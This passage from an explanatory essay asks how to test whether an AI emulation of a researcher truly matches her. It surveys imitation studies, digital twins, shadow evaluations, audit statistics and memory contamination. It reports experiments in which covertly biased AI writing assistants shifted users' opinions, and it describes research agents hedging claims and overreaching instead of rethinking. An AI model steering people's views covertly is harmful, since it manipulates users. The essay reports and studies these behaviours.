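These ratios make the preference look larger than it is. If readers pick the machine's passage 74% of the time, the odds are 74 to 26 for the machine and 26 to 74 for the human, and dividing one by the other gives about 8. On style, trained writers went from preferring the machine roughly 29% of the time to 74%, which is still a reversal. The fine-tuned model beat the human imitators on style for 29 of the 30 authors it covered. How much an author had published made little difference, and fine-tuning and generating text cost a median of $81 per author.

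The human competitors were other writers imitating the authors, not the authors themselves. The study therefore shows that a fine-tuned model can imitate an author better than a skilled human imitator can, which is the standard Turing set for his game, but not that anyone would mistake the model's writing for Margaret Atwood's own.

Software can still detect imitations made by prompting alone. In 2026, the political commentator Richard Hanania wrote two short articles, one on a Senate race in Maine and one on housing policy, and had Claude Opus 4.7 and ChatGPT write their own versions. For *Can AI Replace Me Already?*, he asked his readers on X and Substack which of the three versions of each article was his. Of 613 people, 67% were right about the first article. Of 592, 47% were right about the second, and 38% chose Claude's version. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time. Pangram,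 a program that detects AI writing, classified all six texts correctly.

Chakrabarty and colleagues found that the same program flagged 97% of the passages by prompted models but only 3% of those by fine-tuned ones. The detector result in Hanania's test is therefore weak evidence about a fine-tuned emulation, because fine-tuning would have removed many of the habits, such as overusing clichés, that give AI writing away.

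Familiarity with Hanania's work did not help his readers much, but their confidence did predict their accuracy. On the first article, the most confident readers were right 81% of the time, and those with no confidence in their ability were right 48% of the time. In the second article, Claude's version argued against people who want a strongman like El Salvador's president Nayib Bukele, and remarked that most of them couldn't name three Salvadoran cabinet ministers. One reader cited this passage as characteristic of Hanania. Of the 32 people who mentioned Bukele or El Salvador when explaining their choice, 22 had chosen wrongly. Hanania liked the spirit of the remark but wouldn't have made it. He points out that he can't name a single Salvadoran minister himself, and he thinks the remark attacks people for the wrong thing. His readers had no way of knowing this, which is a small piece of evidence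 for asking the person being imitated.

He also reports that Claude correctly named him as the author of about 500 unpublished words on the *Iliad*, a topic he had never published on, so changing the subject may not be enough to hide an author's identity.

Ordinary people may be harder to imitate than famous ones. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) had several models imitate about 400 people, giving them five samples of each person's writing and a summary of what the new text should say. Software then judged whether the results matched each person's habits. The models did fairly well on news articles and emails but struggled with blogs and forum posts. Giving them more samples helped only a little, and detectors could still identify most of the texts as AI-generated. A researcher's papers are closer in formality to news articles than to blog posts, so style may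 be the easy part of imitating a researcher.

These experiments differ in how much of the content people handed to the machine.

| Test | What the machine received | What the judges decided |
|---|---|---|
| Schwitzgebel and colleagues | The question | Which of five answers Dennett wrote |
| Chakrabarty and colleagues | A detailed account of what the passage should contain | Which imitation was closer in style, and which was better written |
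| Hanania | The topic, his opinions, and the main arguments and comparisons | Which of three articles he wrote |
| Wang and colleagues | Five samples and a summary of the text | Whether the style matched the person's (judged by software) |

Only the Dennett model had to work out what to say, and it produced a good number of answers that no expert would attribute to him. In the other three tests, a person had already done most of the thinking. An emulated researcher has to supply the content itself, so a high style score in a test where a person did most of the thinking shows very little about whether it would choose the right experiment. In the tests with human judges, the judges either said, as outsiders, whether they recognized the text as the person's, or assessed its style and quality. None of these tests had the person imitated say whether they stood by the text, or had anyone judge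 whether it was correct.

### Imitating a person's answers

Social scientists have tested the content of imitations' answers without considering style. They call a language model that has one person's data in its prompt a *digital twin*. They compare the twin's answer to a question with the person's own, which serves as the reference answer, and use no human judge.

The most quoted result comes from the interview-based agents that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports the headline figure as 85% relative accuracy on the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire. Because people don't always repeat their own answers, Park's team divided the agents' accuracy by the accuracy with which people reproduced their own answers. For example, if people repeat 80% of their answers and the agents match 68% of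 them, the relative accuracy is 85%. Peng and colleagues object that the data aren't public and that outsiders can't tell how much the interviews had already covered the survey's questions.

They ran a larger test with twins of about 2,000 people who had each answered over 500 questions on their personality, abilities, finances and habits of thought. They invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as how willing they would be to share a particular article, and put the same questions to the twins. They calculated accuracy by subtracting the gap between the two answers, as a share of the scale's range, from 100%. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 83%.

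| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with people's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 74.8% | 0.20 |
| 14 facts such as age, income and political party | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| Nothing | 73.4% | 0.08 |
| No model, random answers | 62.9% | 0.00 |

A model given no information about the individuals came close to 75% accuracy, because many people give similar answers and the model can roughly predict them. The last column measures something harder: whether people who gave higher answers to a question than others had twins that did too. The full twins did best on this, but their correlation of 0.20 is weak. Park's team had reported a much higher correlation, but they calculated it across questions for each person. A model that can predict which statements most people agree with will do well on that measure whoever it is imitating.

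*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports the same result for personality. Models that estimated people's traits from their writing could have a low average error even when their estimates stayed close to what they would have guessed about anyone. GPT-4 was the clearest exception, but only in some cases.

An organiser who counts how often an emulation matches the researcher's reference answers should also count how often the same base model matches them when given no information about her. Suppose the emulation proposes the same experiment as she does on 45 problems out of 100. If the base model does so on 42, the emulation has captured what is typical of her field but hardly anything specific to her.

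Digital twins also lack many of people's ordinary mistakes. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, gave twins built from the same 500 answers a set of classic experiments on biased judgement. The twins reproduced between 5 and 11 of the 16 effects that the human participants showed, depending on the model. In one experiment, people estimate how many countries there are in Africa after seeing an arbitrary number, which pulls their estimates towards it. Twins built on three of the models gave the correct figure, 54, at least 93% of the time. In another, about 45% of people typically refuse a vaccine that carries a small risk, while twins built on five of the models refused between 0.2% and 9.4% of the time.

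This affects which errors the imitation shares with the person. If the base model's own answer is more accurate than the person's, the imitation may not repeat their mistake, which makes it less faithful but more often right. The vaccine and Africa questions are textbook examples, though, so the model's training data probably covered them. When a researcher holds a false belief about a question that nobody has tested, the model has no better answer to replace it with.

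Zhang and Ma also found that when the twins filled in a personality questionnaire, giving the model a selection of relevant answers worked nearly as well as giving it everything the team had, while demographic facts alone worked poorly. This suggests that, for imitating a researcher, ten papers on the subject of the question may be more useful than two hundred on other subjects. Giving the twins the date made little difference when they imitated people's answers at a particular point in the COVID-19 pandemic, so an organiser who wants the researcher's 2026 views can't assume that writing "2026" in the prompt will produce them.

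### Imitating how researchers think

*Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of how well models imitate the reasoning of 217 AI researchers. The team sorted each researcher's first-author papers by topic and held back the most recent topic. Models read about the researcher's earlier work, then had to reason through problems from the held-back papers as that researcher would. The team used the researcher's published introduction as the reference answer, because introductions explain what the problem is, why it matters and how the researcher approached it.

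Three senior doctoral students read 100 results for each set-up and put each into one of four categories.

| Model and what it had read | Unrelated to the researcher's thinking | Imitated past work | Tried to transfer their thinking and failed | Transferred it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, earlier topics | 9% | 51% | 38% | 2% |
| GPT-5.1, other papers on the new topic | 3% | 26% | 67% | 4% |
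| Qwen3, earlier topics | 11% | 58% | 31% | 0% |
| Qwen3, other papers on the new topic | 3% | 35% | 60% | 1% |

Given a new subject, the models mostly reused specific methods and experimental set-ups from the old papers. An automated judge also scored, from 1 to 5, how closely GPT-5.1's reasoning matched the published introduction. The average score was 3.62 with the researcher's own history, 3.49 with a random colleague's history and 3.64 with no history. As with the digital twins, the model did about as well without information about the person it was imitating.

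The 0–4% may not accurately measure how badly the models did. The students agreed with each other only moderately (a score of 0.43, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). They had to infer a stranger's way of thinking from published papers, and the researchers themselves might have recognised more or less than the students did. Real researchers also often reuse an old method on a new subject, so "imitated past work" isn't always a failure of imitation. And an introduction is a tidied account that co-authors and reviewers have influenced.

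The benchmark suggests that a model can get better at imitating researchers' voices without getting better at imitating their reasoning. When Gu, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on researchers' papers, with a separate version for each researcher, the reasoning scores barely changed. Training a single model on all the researchers made its wording overlap more with the real introductions, but most of its reasoning scores fell. The literary experiments used a much larger model, so the contrast with them is only suggestive.

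### When the original is the judge

The two doctoral researchers in *TIGER* judged ideas blind, but none of the ideas were their own. No philosopher appears to have taken a blind test that included their own work either, though some tests come close.

Before turning to Dennett, Schwitzgebel's team fine-tuned GPT-3 on Schwitzgebel's own blog, which has over a million words of philosophy. They reported that even a smaller version of GPT-3 could sometimes sustain an argument for several hundred words, but this was an informal impression, and they knew what had written the text. For *It's not a representation of me* (2025), 26 people rated clones of their own voices on a scale from 1% to 100%. They heard their real recording first and then the clones, all labeled, so the ratings measure how close a clone seemed to the real voice when the listener already knew it was a clone.

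*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), a survey led by Honglin Bao and James Evans of the University of Chicago, had scientists assess AI-generated hypotheses for the puzzle in one of their own papers. The AI systems were not imitating the scientists. The survey asked the scientists how well they remembered the paper, on a five-point scale, and counted ratings only from those who answered 3 or more, whereas a recognition test would need ratings from those who remembered it poorly.

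The novelist Vauhini Vara has probably come closest to being the person imitated in a blind review. According to Lit Hub's *When AI Tries to Sound Like Us*, she persuaded Chakrabarty to let her compete with a language model trained on all her published work. The model wrote its own versions of passages from her then-unpublished novel, based on descriptions of them. Vara could not always identify her own writing among the samples. She also tested friends, one of whom was sure that the novelist Karan Mahajan would do best, since he is a writer and has known Vara for decades. Mahajan couldn't tell her work from the model's either.

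In this conversation, Vara discusses an informal, unscored test that she deliberately made harder by choosing passages she thought would be tricky, including a couple of her own that she thought might pass for AI. Her novel was unpublished, so the model can't have memorised it, and in that respect the passages resemble a new problem. But the descriptions told the model what to write. Vara said the test hurt her sense of her originality, because she prides herself on doing something new in each project.

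Mahajan described how readers might explain away flaws in an imitation. If a book sounded slightly less like Vara than usual, he could assume she had "dialed down her style", as many authors do late in their careers. A researcher judging an emulation of herself can do the same. She knows her views and habits have changed, so she may attribute an answer that isn't quite like her to a year she doesn't remember well.

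V. V. Ganeshananthan, who was interviewing Vara, had been through something similar with one sentence. A teacher sent her essays that students had written about her novel *Brotherless Night*, and one quoted a line that sounded like her, though she didn't remember writing it. She searched the novel and found that the line wasn't in it.

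## What it costs to have the original solve the same problems

Vauhini Vara could compare the model's passages with a novel she had already written. When the problem is new, the original researcher has no earlier text to use and has to solve it without seeing the emulation's answer. That takes up the time the emulation was meant to save.

The original researcher can probably sketch an answer to a research question in an afternoon, but a worked answer could easily take her two days. The test that rules out an accuracy of 60% needs about 150 pairs, so she would spend 300 working days on reference answers. That is about 16 months, at around 220 working days a year, before she judges any pairs.

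Whether this is worth it depends on how much people use the emulation afterwards. If it answers 3,000 questions she would never have reached, the time she spent on reference answers works out to less than an hour per question. If it answers only 100, she could have answered them all herself in 200 days. Builders also tend to keep changing their systems. If they move the emulation to a new base model every six months, each version will be out of date before she has finished testing it.

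Each problem is also new to her only once, so if the emulation fails and is retrained, the next test needs new problems. A second attempt brings the total to 600 working days. A program can still compare later versions of the emulation with the old reference answers, as long as nobody adds those answers to the training material and she still agrees with them.

Her reference answers are research too, so this time isn't all wasted. If the organisers choose questions she was going to work on anyway, she loses little. But people want the emulation for questions she would never get to, and her next projects may not resemble those.

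### What other evaluations pay experts

Few evaluators of AI systems pay for human answers. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI systems build AI agents, notes that human baselines are rare in its field. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) says one reason is that recruiting, coordinating and measuring people is far slower and more expensive than running a fixed set of questions.

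The highest recent figure is from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which compared AI models with 24 experts on eight machine learning research tasks. An average attempt cost $9,123 for an expert, including salary at $119 an hour, and $282 for the best model, Claude Opus 5.5. Most of the experts' cost must have been salary, so an attempt probably took about 75 hours, or more than nine working days. At the same hourly rate, 300 eight-hour days would cost about $286,000.

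Shorter tasks are much cheaper. For *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biology tasks for AI agents, biologists with a PhD or similar experience received $200 for each task they finished, with a limit of five hours per task. At that rate, 150 answers would cost $30,000. But any qualified biologist could do those tasks, so the organisers could hire several at once. An emulation has only one original, and she has to solve the problems one at a time, whatever the budget.

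The organisers also have to decide whether she may use AI tools. Both of these studies barred their experts from using AI, except that Jaffe and Sherburn allowed it for writing and running code. The people who set the standard for *AppSci-Bench* could use an AI coding assistant. If the original normally works with an assistant, banning it would make her answers less typical of her. But if the assistant and the emulation share a base model, her answers may match the emulation's because of that model and not because the emulation resembles her. One compromise would be to let the assistant search the literature and write code, but not suggest an approach.

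### Work the original has finished but not published

Reference answers take the least extra work when the original has already written them but not published them. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used unpublished work to test AI agents that weren't imitating anyone. They call the method a *shadow evaluation*.

The test used two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public. One was about whether people can measure and control a language model's "personas" by changing its weights. The other was about detecting when a model for tabular data is losing accuracy on new data. These researchers wrote a research question for the agent without hinting at promising approaches, and helped to set its budget. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of model credit, further credit for experiments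 and full access to the web. It had to produce a paper good enough for a leading conference, which the researchers then reviewed.

They rejected both papers, giving the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the one on detection 1 out of 6. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the detection paper, objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model without success and then made "a huge leap" to the conclusion that no such signal could work. Before the experiment, twelve collaborators had given a median estimate of 30% for the chance of at least a weak acceptance. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways when Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detection task with it.

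Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them. Kirgis and colleagues argue that the papers were too poor for this to matter much. Newer models may do better. In Jaffe and Sherburn's study, Opus 5.5 used computing time more efficiently than the best human experts, but the tasks had a quick and reliable score, which open research questions lack.

An organiser testing an emulation could use the same method. The original would already have spent months on the reference answer and would know the problem better than any outside reviewer. She would still have to grade the emulation's work. In the shadow evaluations, grading took days for each paper, which is one reason Kirgis and colleagues studied only two.

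The method has other limits:

- **Leaks.** Kirgis and colleagues only had to make sure that the answers weren't on the web. An emulation may have learned from its original's emails, notes and drafts, so the builders would have to leave out everything from after the project began.
- **Numbers.** A researcher may finish only a few papers a year, and each one stops being useful once it is public. The personas paper has already come out.
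- **Selection.** People tend to finish the projects that go well. If the organisers leave out the projects she abandoned, they won't learn whether the emulation would have abandoned them too.
- **Memory.** She knows her own recent project too well for anyone to test whether she can recognise it.

### Whether to solve first or review first

The reviewers in the shadow evaluations had already solved the problem when they read the agent's work, and this clearly helped them. Nguyen could confirm from his own experience that the agent's signals don't work, whereas an outsider would have had to trust the paper or repeat the experiments.

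Having a solution can also make a reviewer less fair to other solutions. David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, commented that the agent's paper "misses the point of our paper", though the agent had never seen that paper. He said he wouldn't put this comment in a real review. The original researcher could easily do the same, and judge whether the emulation did what she did instead of whether it answered the question. According to Krisch, in *Tough Crowd*, a study of peer review found that experts were harsher on papers close to their own work, though they may also have noticed more real flaws.

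This strictness is a problem only when the organisers ask her whether she endorses an answer or whether it is correct, because she should then accept any sound approach.

Reviewers may be less stubborn than this suggests. *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (Liu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial with 108 researchers, which found no significant evidence that reviewers cling to their first scores when they get new information. However, a score is probably easier to give up than a solution that took two days.

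If the original researcher reviews the emulation's answer without solving the problem first, she risks *anchoring*, or staying too close to the first answer she saw. Some of the strongest evidence comes from radiology. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

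| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the most experienced radiologists still got more than half of these mammograms wrong. Training doesn't seem to solve the problem either. *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, reports a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received flawed suggestions still scored significantly lower. An original has more time to read a research answer than a radiologist has to read a mammogram, but on a novel problem she has less experience of what the right answer looks like.

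Other results seem to suggest that the order hardly matters. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 clinicians diagnose written cases. Clinicians scored 85% if they saw an AI system's opinion before giving their own, 82% if they saw it afterward, and 75% without AI. The difference between the first two groups was not significant, although those who saw the AI's opinion first did better on final diagnoses and next steps. The AI alone did at least as well as either group, so relying on it did little harm. But a blind review uses the original's verdict to judge how good the emulation is, and her verdict can't show that if she has simply adopted the emulation's view.

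Everett and colleagues also found that the AI system anchored on the clinician's diagnoses. In a sample of their cases, its supposedly independent opinion included all three diagnoses 48% of the time if it had seen them first, and 3% of the time if it hadn't. The organisers therefore have to keep the reference answers away from the emulation until it has finished.

A quicker compromise is for the original to commit to a rough answer before she reads the emulation's. *Who Goes First?* (2022) tested a similar arrangement with 19 veterinary radiologists, who in one version saw the AI's findings only after making a provisional decision. The original could spend an hour on a provisional answer and also list what any good answer would have to do, including answers that take a different approach from hers. This should protect her somewhat against both biases, though an hour's thought would protect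 her less against a persuasive wrong answer than two days' work.

The organisers can also measure how much solving the problems first affects her reviews. They could have her solve 20 randomly chosen problems before reviewing the emulation's answers, and review its answers to another 20 without solving them. If she endorses 60% of the answers in the first group and 90% in the second, solving first matters, but the organisers would still have to work out whether she was too harsh in the first group or too lenient in the second.

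### Plans instead of full solutions

If the original writes a one-hour plan for each problem instead of a full solution, 150 problems take her about 19 working days. In the closest existing case, Jaffe and Sherburn's study, the experts and AI models described experiments instead of coding them, and a separate AI system ran the experiments and reported the results. Opus 4.8 did about as well this way as when it did everything itself, so separating the planning from the coding seems to have done little harm to performance.

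But the experts' attempts still took a lot of resources, because they kept planning new experiments as the results came in. Asking for a single plan would take fewer, but it would leave out everything after the first result, which is where the agents in the shadow evaluations failed. When their first experiments went badly, the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats instead of rethinking the project. The original researchers on both papers found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early approaches, so a test of first steps alone would have made the agents look like good matches for the researchers who later rejected their papers.

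Jaffe and Sherburn also noticed that the best human experts began by measuring how much their results varied from run to run, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, one of the strongest models in the study, rarely repeated an experiment to check its results.

The organisers can recover some of this by giving the original and the emulation the same first experiment and the same disappointing result, then asking each what to do next. This takes the original perhaps another hour per problem and tests how the emulation reacts to failure. It can't show whether the emulation would notice a failure by itself, because the organisers have pointed it out.

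Forecasts would be even quicker. Jaffe and Sherburn asked AI models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the results of earlier ones. An original and her emulation could each make such predictions in a few minutes, and running the experiments would show whose were closer. That would test part of their judgement, but not how they choose experiments.

### Solving a random sample

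In an audit, the emulation answers a large set of questions, and the original solves only a few of them. Suppose the emulation answers 1,000 questions and the organisers then draw 30 at random. The original solves those 30 in 60 working days, before seeing the emulation's answers. Because the draw happens after the emulation has answered, its builders can't give those questions special attention. If the emulation's answers match hers on 24 of the 30, the estimated match rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of 61% to 92%.

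An audit can estimate the average quality of the answers well, but it can easily miss rare, dangerous errors. If one answer in 100 is dangerously wrong, a sample of 30 has a 74% chance of including none of those answers. The organisers can partly correct for this by sampling important questions more heavily, for example by drawing 20 from the 100 most important and 10 from the other 900. If the emulation matches her on 14 of the 20 and nine of the 10, the overall estimate is 0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 90%, or 88%. The 70% figure for the important questions is probably more useful.

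The sample has to be random. Having the emulation ask the original for help whenever it is unsure might also save her time, but those questions can't replace the sample, because the emulation may be sure of a wrong answer.

The original researcher can also keep auditing the emulation after the test. Solving two questions a month would take her about four days and give her some chance of noticing when the emulation no longer matches her current views.

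### A few real answers and many machine scores

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced a statistical method of the same name, which combines a few measurements that are hard to get with many predictions that are easy to get. Here the measurement is the original's verdict on whether the emulation's answer matches her own, and an AI system predicts that verdict from the question, the emulation's answer and perhaps her papers.

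The AI scorer will make mistakes, but the organisers can measure them on the problems the original has solved. If it is too generous on those, they reduce its average score on all the others by the same amount. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) writes the estimate as

θ = (λ/U) × Σ g(Wⱼ) + (1/L) × Σ (Zⱼ − λ × g(Wⱼ))

The first sum runs over the U problems she hasn't solved, and the second over the L problems she has. Zⱼ is her verdict, 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch. Wⱼ is the material the scorer reads, and g(Wⱼ) is the score it gives. The organisers choose λ, which sets the scorer's weight. As *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) explains, λ = 1 gives the original method and λ = 0 ignores the scorer. For any λ fixed in advance, the estimate is right on average even if the scorer is biased.

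Suppose the original solves 30 problems and finds that the emulation matches her on 18, or 60%. The scorer counts 21 matches among the same 30, or 70%, because it wrongly accepts three answers. On 600 other problems, it counts 68% as matches. With λ = 1, the estimated match rate is 68% + (60% − 70%), or 58%.

The gain is in precision, and its size depends on how often the scorer agrees with her. The next table also includes a careless scorer. It disagrees with her on eight of the 30 problems, wrongly accepting seven answers and wrongly rejecting one, and it counts 78% of the other 600 as matches. The standard error is the typical size of the estimate's error.

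| Method | Estimated match rate | Standard error | Problems she would have to solve for the same precision without a scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her 30 verdicts alone | 60% | 8.9 points | 30 |
| With the better scorer | 58% | 5.8 points | 71 |
| With the careless scorer | 58% | 8.9 points | 31 |

The better scorer saves her 41 problems, or 82 working days, and the careless one saves her almost nothing. Lowering λ to about 0.5 would reduce the careless scorer's standard error slightly, to 8.1 points.

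These figures are optimistic, because the correction for the better scorer depends on just three mistakes in 30 problems, which is consistent with a true error rate anywhere between 2% and 27%. The method also works only if the 30 problems are a random sample of all 630, nobody has adjusted the scorer to do well on them, and the scorer doesn't see her reference answers to them. It has no reference answers for the other 600, so seeing them for the 30 would make its error rate lower there than on the rest.

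Even a precise estimate covers only the average, so it can't identify which of the 600 answers she would reject. No number of machine scores will reveal the errors she shares with the emulation.

*AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* recommends using AI stand-ins for people mainly in early screening, and running evaluations in phases. Organisers could start by asking the original for 30 one-hour plans, about four days' work, and stop there if the emulation's plans look nothing like hers. If the plans look similar, the organisers could test the emulation on one or two finished but unpublished projects, and ask her for 60 days of full solutions only if it did well on those too.

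## When the original learns from the emulation

A researcher who audits her emulation for years, or uses it in her daily work, will read hundreds of its answers, and some will probably change how she thinks. *Contamination* is a change in the original's views, style or memory caused by exposure to the emulation's outputs. It can make an emulation look like a better copy than it is, because the match rate can also rise when the original becomes more like the emulation.

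Suppose the invented researcher can prove that a monitoring method works either directly or by contradiction. In 2026 she argues by contradiction on 10% of problems, and her emulation does so on 80%. If their choices are independent, they use the same strategy 26% of the time (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2), and the emulation fails the test. But she likes one of its proofs by contradiction, tries the strategy in a paper of her own, and finds that it suits her. By 2027 she also argues by contradiction on 80% of problems. The two now match 68% of the time, as often as she would match herself, and the emulation passes although nobody has changed it.

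If the organisers ask her in 2027 whether she would have said what the emulation says, she will answer yes, and that will be true of her by then. But people trusted her because of judgements she made before she had read any of the emulation's work. Suppose the emulation's proofs by contradiction tend to leave out a case. She might have noticed this in 2026, but by 2027 she leaves the case out too. Shared errors usually come from the original, but she picked this one up from the emulation and is just as unlikely to catch it.

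### Two innocent changes

Researchers change their minds over the years for reasons unrelated to an emulation, such as a new result, a method going out of fashion, or a student's awkward question. These changes usually make an emulation built from a researcher's older papers match her less well, and the builders can respond by adding her recent work.

There is also nothing wrong with the researcher being persuaded by a good argument from the emulation. If she checks the argument, accepts it for reasons she can state and remembers where she read it, she has done what researchers should do. Her opinion on that question is no longer independent of the emulation, but she can tell the organisers, who should then leave the question out of any test of resemblance. The most damaging changes are those she can't report, because she has forgotten where an idea came from or because her opinion shifted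 without her examining an argument.

### Borrowing without knowing it

Psychologists have studied cryptomnesia, or unconscious plagiarism, with a method that Brown and Murphy introduced in 1989. People in a group take turns suggesting ideas. Later each person tries to recall only their own ideas, and then to think of ones that nobody in the group has mentioned. According to Plagiarism Today's *Is Cryptomnesia Real?* (2018), participants passed off other people's ideas as their own in 3 to 9 percent of cases. Some may have done so knowingly. Hollins, Lange and colleagues point out in *Giving and stealing ideas in memory* (2016) that Brown and Murphy required a fixed number of answers, so anyone who ran out of their own had a reason to use someone else's.

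Other experiments have found higher rates of borrowing. In *Eliciting cryptomnesia* (1993), people took turns finding words in puzzles with a "computer partner", then borrowed substantially more than Brown and Murphy's participants had.

People are much more likely to claim a borrowed idea as their own after they have worked on it. Perfect and Stark (2012), in *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall*, had students in groups of four suggest unusual uses for objects such as a brick or a shoe. The students wrote down three improvements to some of the ideas, only imagined others, and did nothing with the rest. A week later, they tried to recall their own ideas. On average, they wrongly claimed 0.26 ideas they had done nothing with, 0.50 they had imagined, and about 1.4 they had improved. A second experiment, with ideas for improving student life, showed the same pattern.

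Students were just as likely to claim an idea as their own whether they had improved it for their own use or for an older person's, so they weren't claiming ideas merely because they had tailored them to their own lives. Perfect and Stark think that improving an idea leaves much the same memories as coming up with it. In their earlier work, the effect grew with delay and persisted when people were offered money to avoid it, and people who improved ideas twice wrongly claimed up to 13 times as many.

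Borrowing ideas in new work seems to have a different cause. Perfect and Stark report an experiment in which each participant suggested ideas with a partner who posed as either an expert or a novice, but made the same suggestions in both roles. The partner's supposed expertise did not affect which ideas people later recalled as their own, but it did affect how often they repeated the partner's ideas when trying to think of new ones. The same could happen with an emulation, since a researcher will find few sources more credible than a system built to think as she does.

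People also mistake their own ideas for someone else's. When Hollins and colleagues had pairs take turns suggesting ideas and then recall them, participants credited their own ideas to their partner more often than they claimed their partner's. So an original who has only read the emulation's ideas may credit it with some of hers, while one who has developed its ideas is more likely to claim them as her own.

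### The AI Memory Gap

The most relevant experiment on source memory, *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2026), recruited 184 people online and gave each of them eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the ocean. For each problem, participants supplied five ideas of one to three keywords. They thought of the ideas themselves for half the problems and took them from a chatbot running GPT-4.1 mini for the other half. They then wrote a sentence explaining each idea, again either alone or with the chatbot. With the chatbot, they could only paste its text and delete parts of it, so the words were clearly the chatbot's.

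About six days later, the participants saw their 40 sentences again, mixed with 20 they had never seen. For each sentence, they said whether they remembered working on it. If they did, they also said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with the AI, whether they had written the sentence alone or with the AI, and how sure they were. Fewer than one in ten had guessed that the second session would be about remembering earlier ideas.

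The table shows how often a statistical model of the results expects people to answer correctly.

| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Remembered working on it | Right about the idea's source | Right about the sentence's source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 97.6% | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| Chatbot | Person | 97.3% | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Person | Chatbot | 94.7% | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 87.9% | 79.3% | 89.2% |

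When the chatbot supplied the idea and the person wrote the sentence, the odds of correctly naming the idea's source were 95% lower than when the person had done both. When the person supplied the idea and the chatbot wrote the sentence, the odds were 86% lower. As in the literary experiments, the drop in odds looks larger than the drop in accuracy. People who had done everything themselves were right about 12 times for each mistake, while those who had put the chatbot's idea into words were right about 0.6 times for each mistake. The second group did worse than a coin toss because they usually took the chatbot's idea for their own.

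The pattern suggests that many participants assumed the idea had come from whoever wrote the sentence. That assumption would be right when one source had supplied both and wrong when the sources differed. The test may have partly caused this, because participants didn't see the original keywords. But a researcher who finds a proof strategy in her own draft has the same evidence, and may well reason the same way.

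Zindulka and colleagues also estimated that people remembered, rather than guessed, the source of 39% of the ideas and 62% of the sentences they recognised. When they guessed, they tended to credit themselves with ideas and the AI with sentences. This is a bad combination for a blind review, because the organisers care mainly about the ideas and edit the wording anyway.

People could not tell when their memory was failing. Participants who had explained the chatbot's ideas reported an average confidence of 80 out of 100 about where those ideas came from, and were slightly more confident when they were wrong. They also claimed to remember 39% of the sentences they had never seen about problems they had worked on, although each contained a distinctive proper name.

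The participants produced 40 ideas in one sitting, and a researcher would have fewer to keep apart. But she would have months to forget them instead of six days, and she would have developed each idea far beyond one sentence.

### Opinions and style

Writing with an AI system can also shift people's opinions, whether or not they remember its suggestions. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others had a GPT-3 assistant that suggested how to continue their text and that the researchers had secretly instructed to favour one side. People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue that it was good, and the opposing assistant had a similar effect in the other direction.

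In a survey straight afterwards, 45% of the people who had written with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The effect was small, and the survey can't show whether it lasted. Jakesch and colleagues also chose a topic on which few people have entrenched views. An original's views on her specialism are firmer, but on a novel problem she may have hardly any.

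Only 10% of people whose assistant shared their opinion noticed that its suggestions were one-sided, compared with 30% of those whose assistant disagreed with them. A good emulation usually agrees with the researcher it imitates, so she may be especially slow to notice when its views are slightly more one-sided than hers.

Warning the original that the emulation could influence her probably won't help. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two later experiments with 2,582 people, whose attitudes also moved towards the assistant's position. Warning them about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the effect. The assistant influenced people more than the same suggestions shown as plain text. So an original who only reads finished answers for a test will probably be influenced less than one who drafts her papers with the emulation.

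Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, studied how this happens by interviewing 19 people while replaying recordings of their writing sessions with an opinionated assistant, and by analysing logs of 1,291 sessions. Writers often read a suggestion before they had finished forming their own idea, and then developed the suggested one. Topics the assistant raised were more likely to appear in the finished essay, even after the researchers allowed for text that writers had accepted directly. The writers felt in full control because they could always edit the result. They were developing a machine's idea in their own words, which Zindulka and colleagues found was the hardest case to remember correctly.

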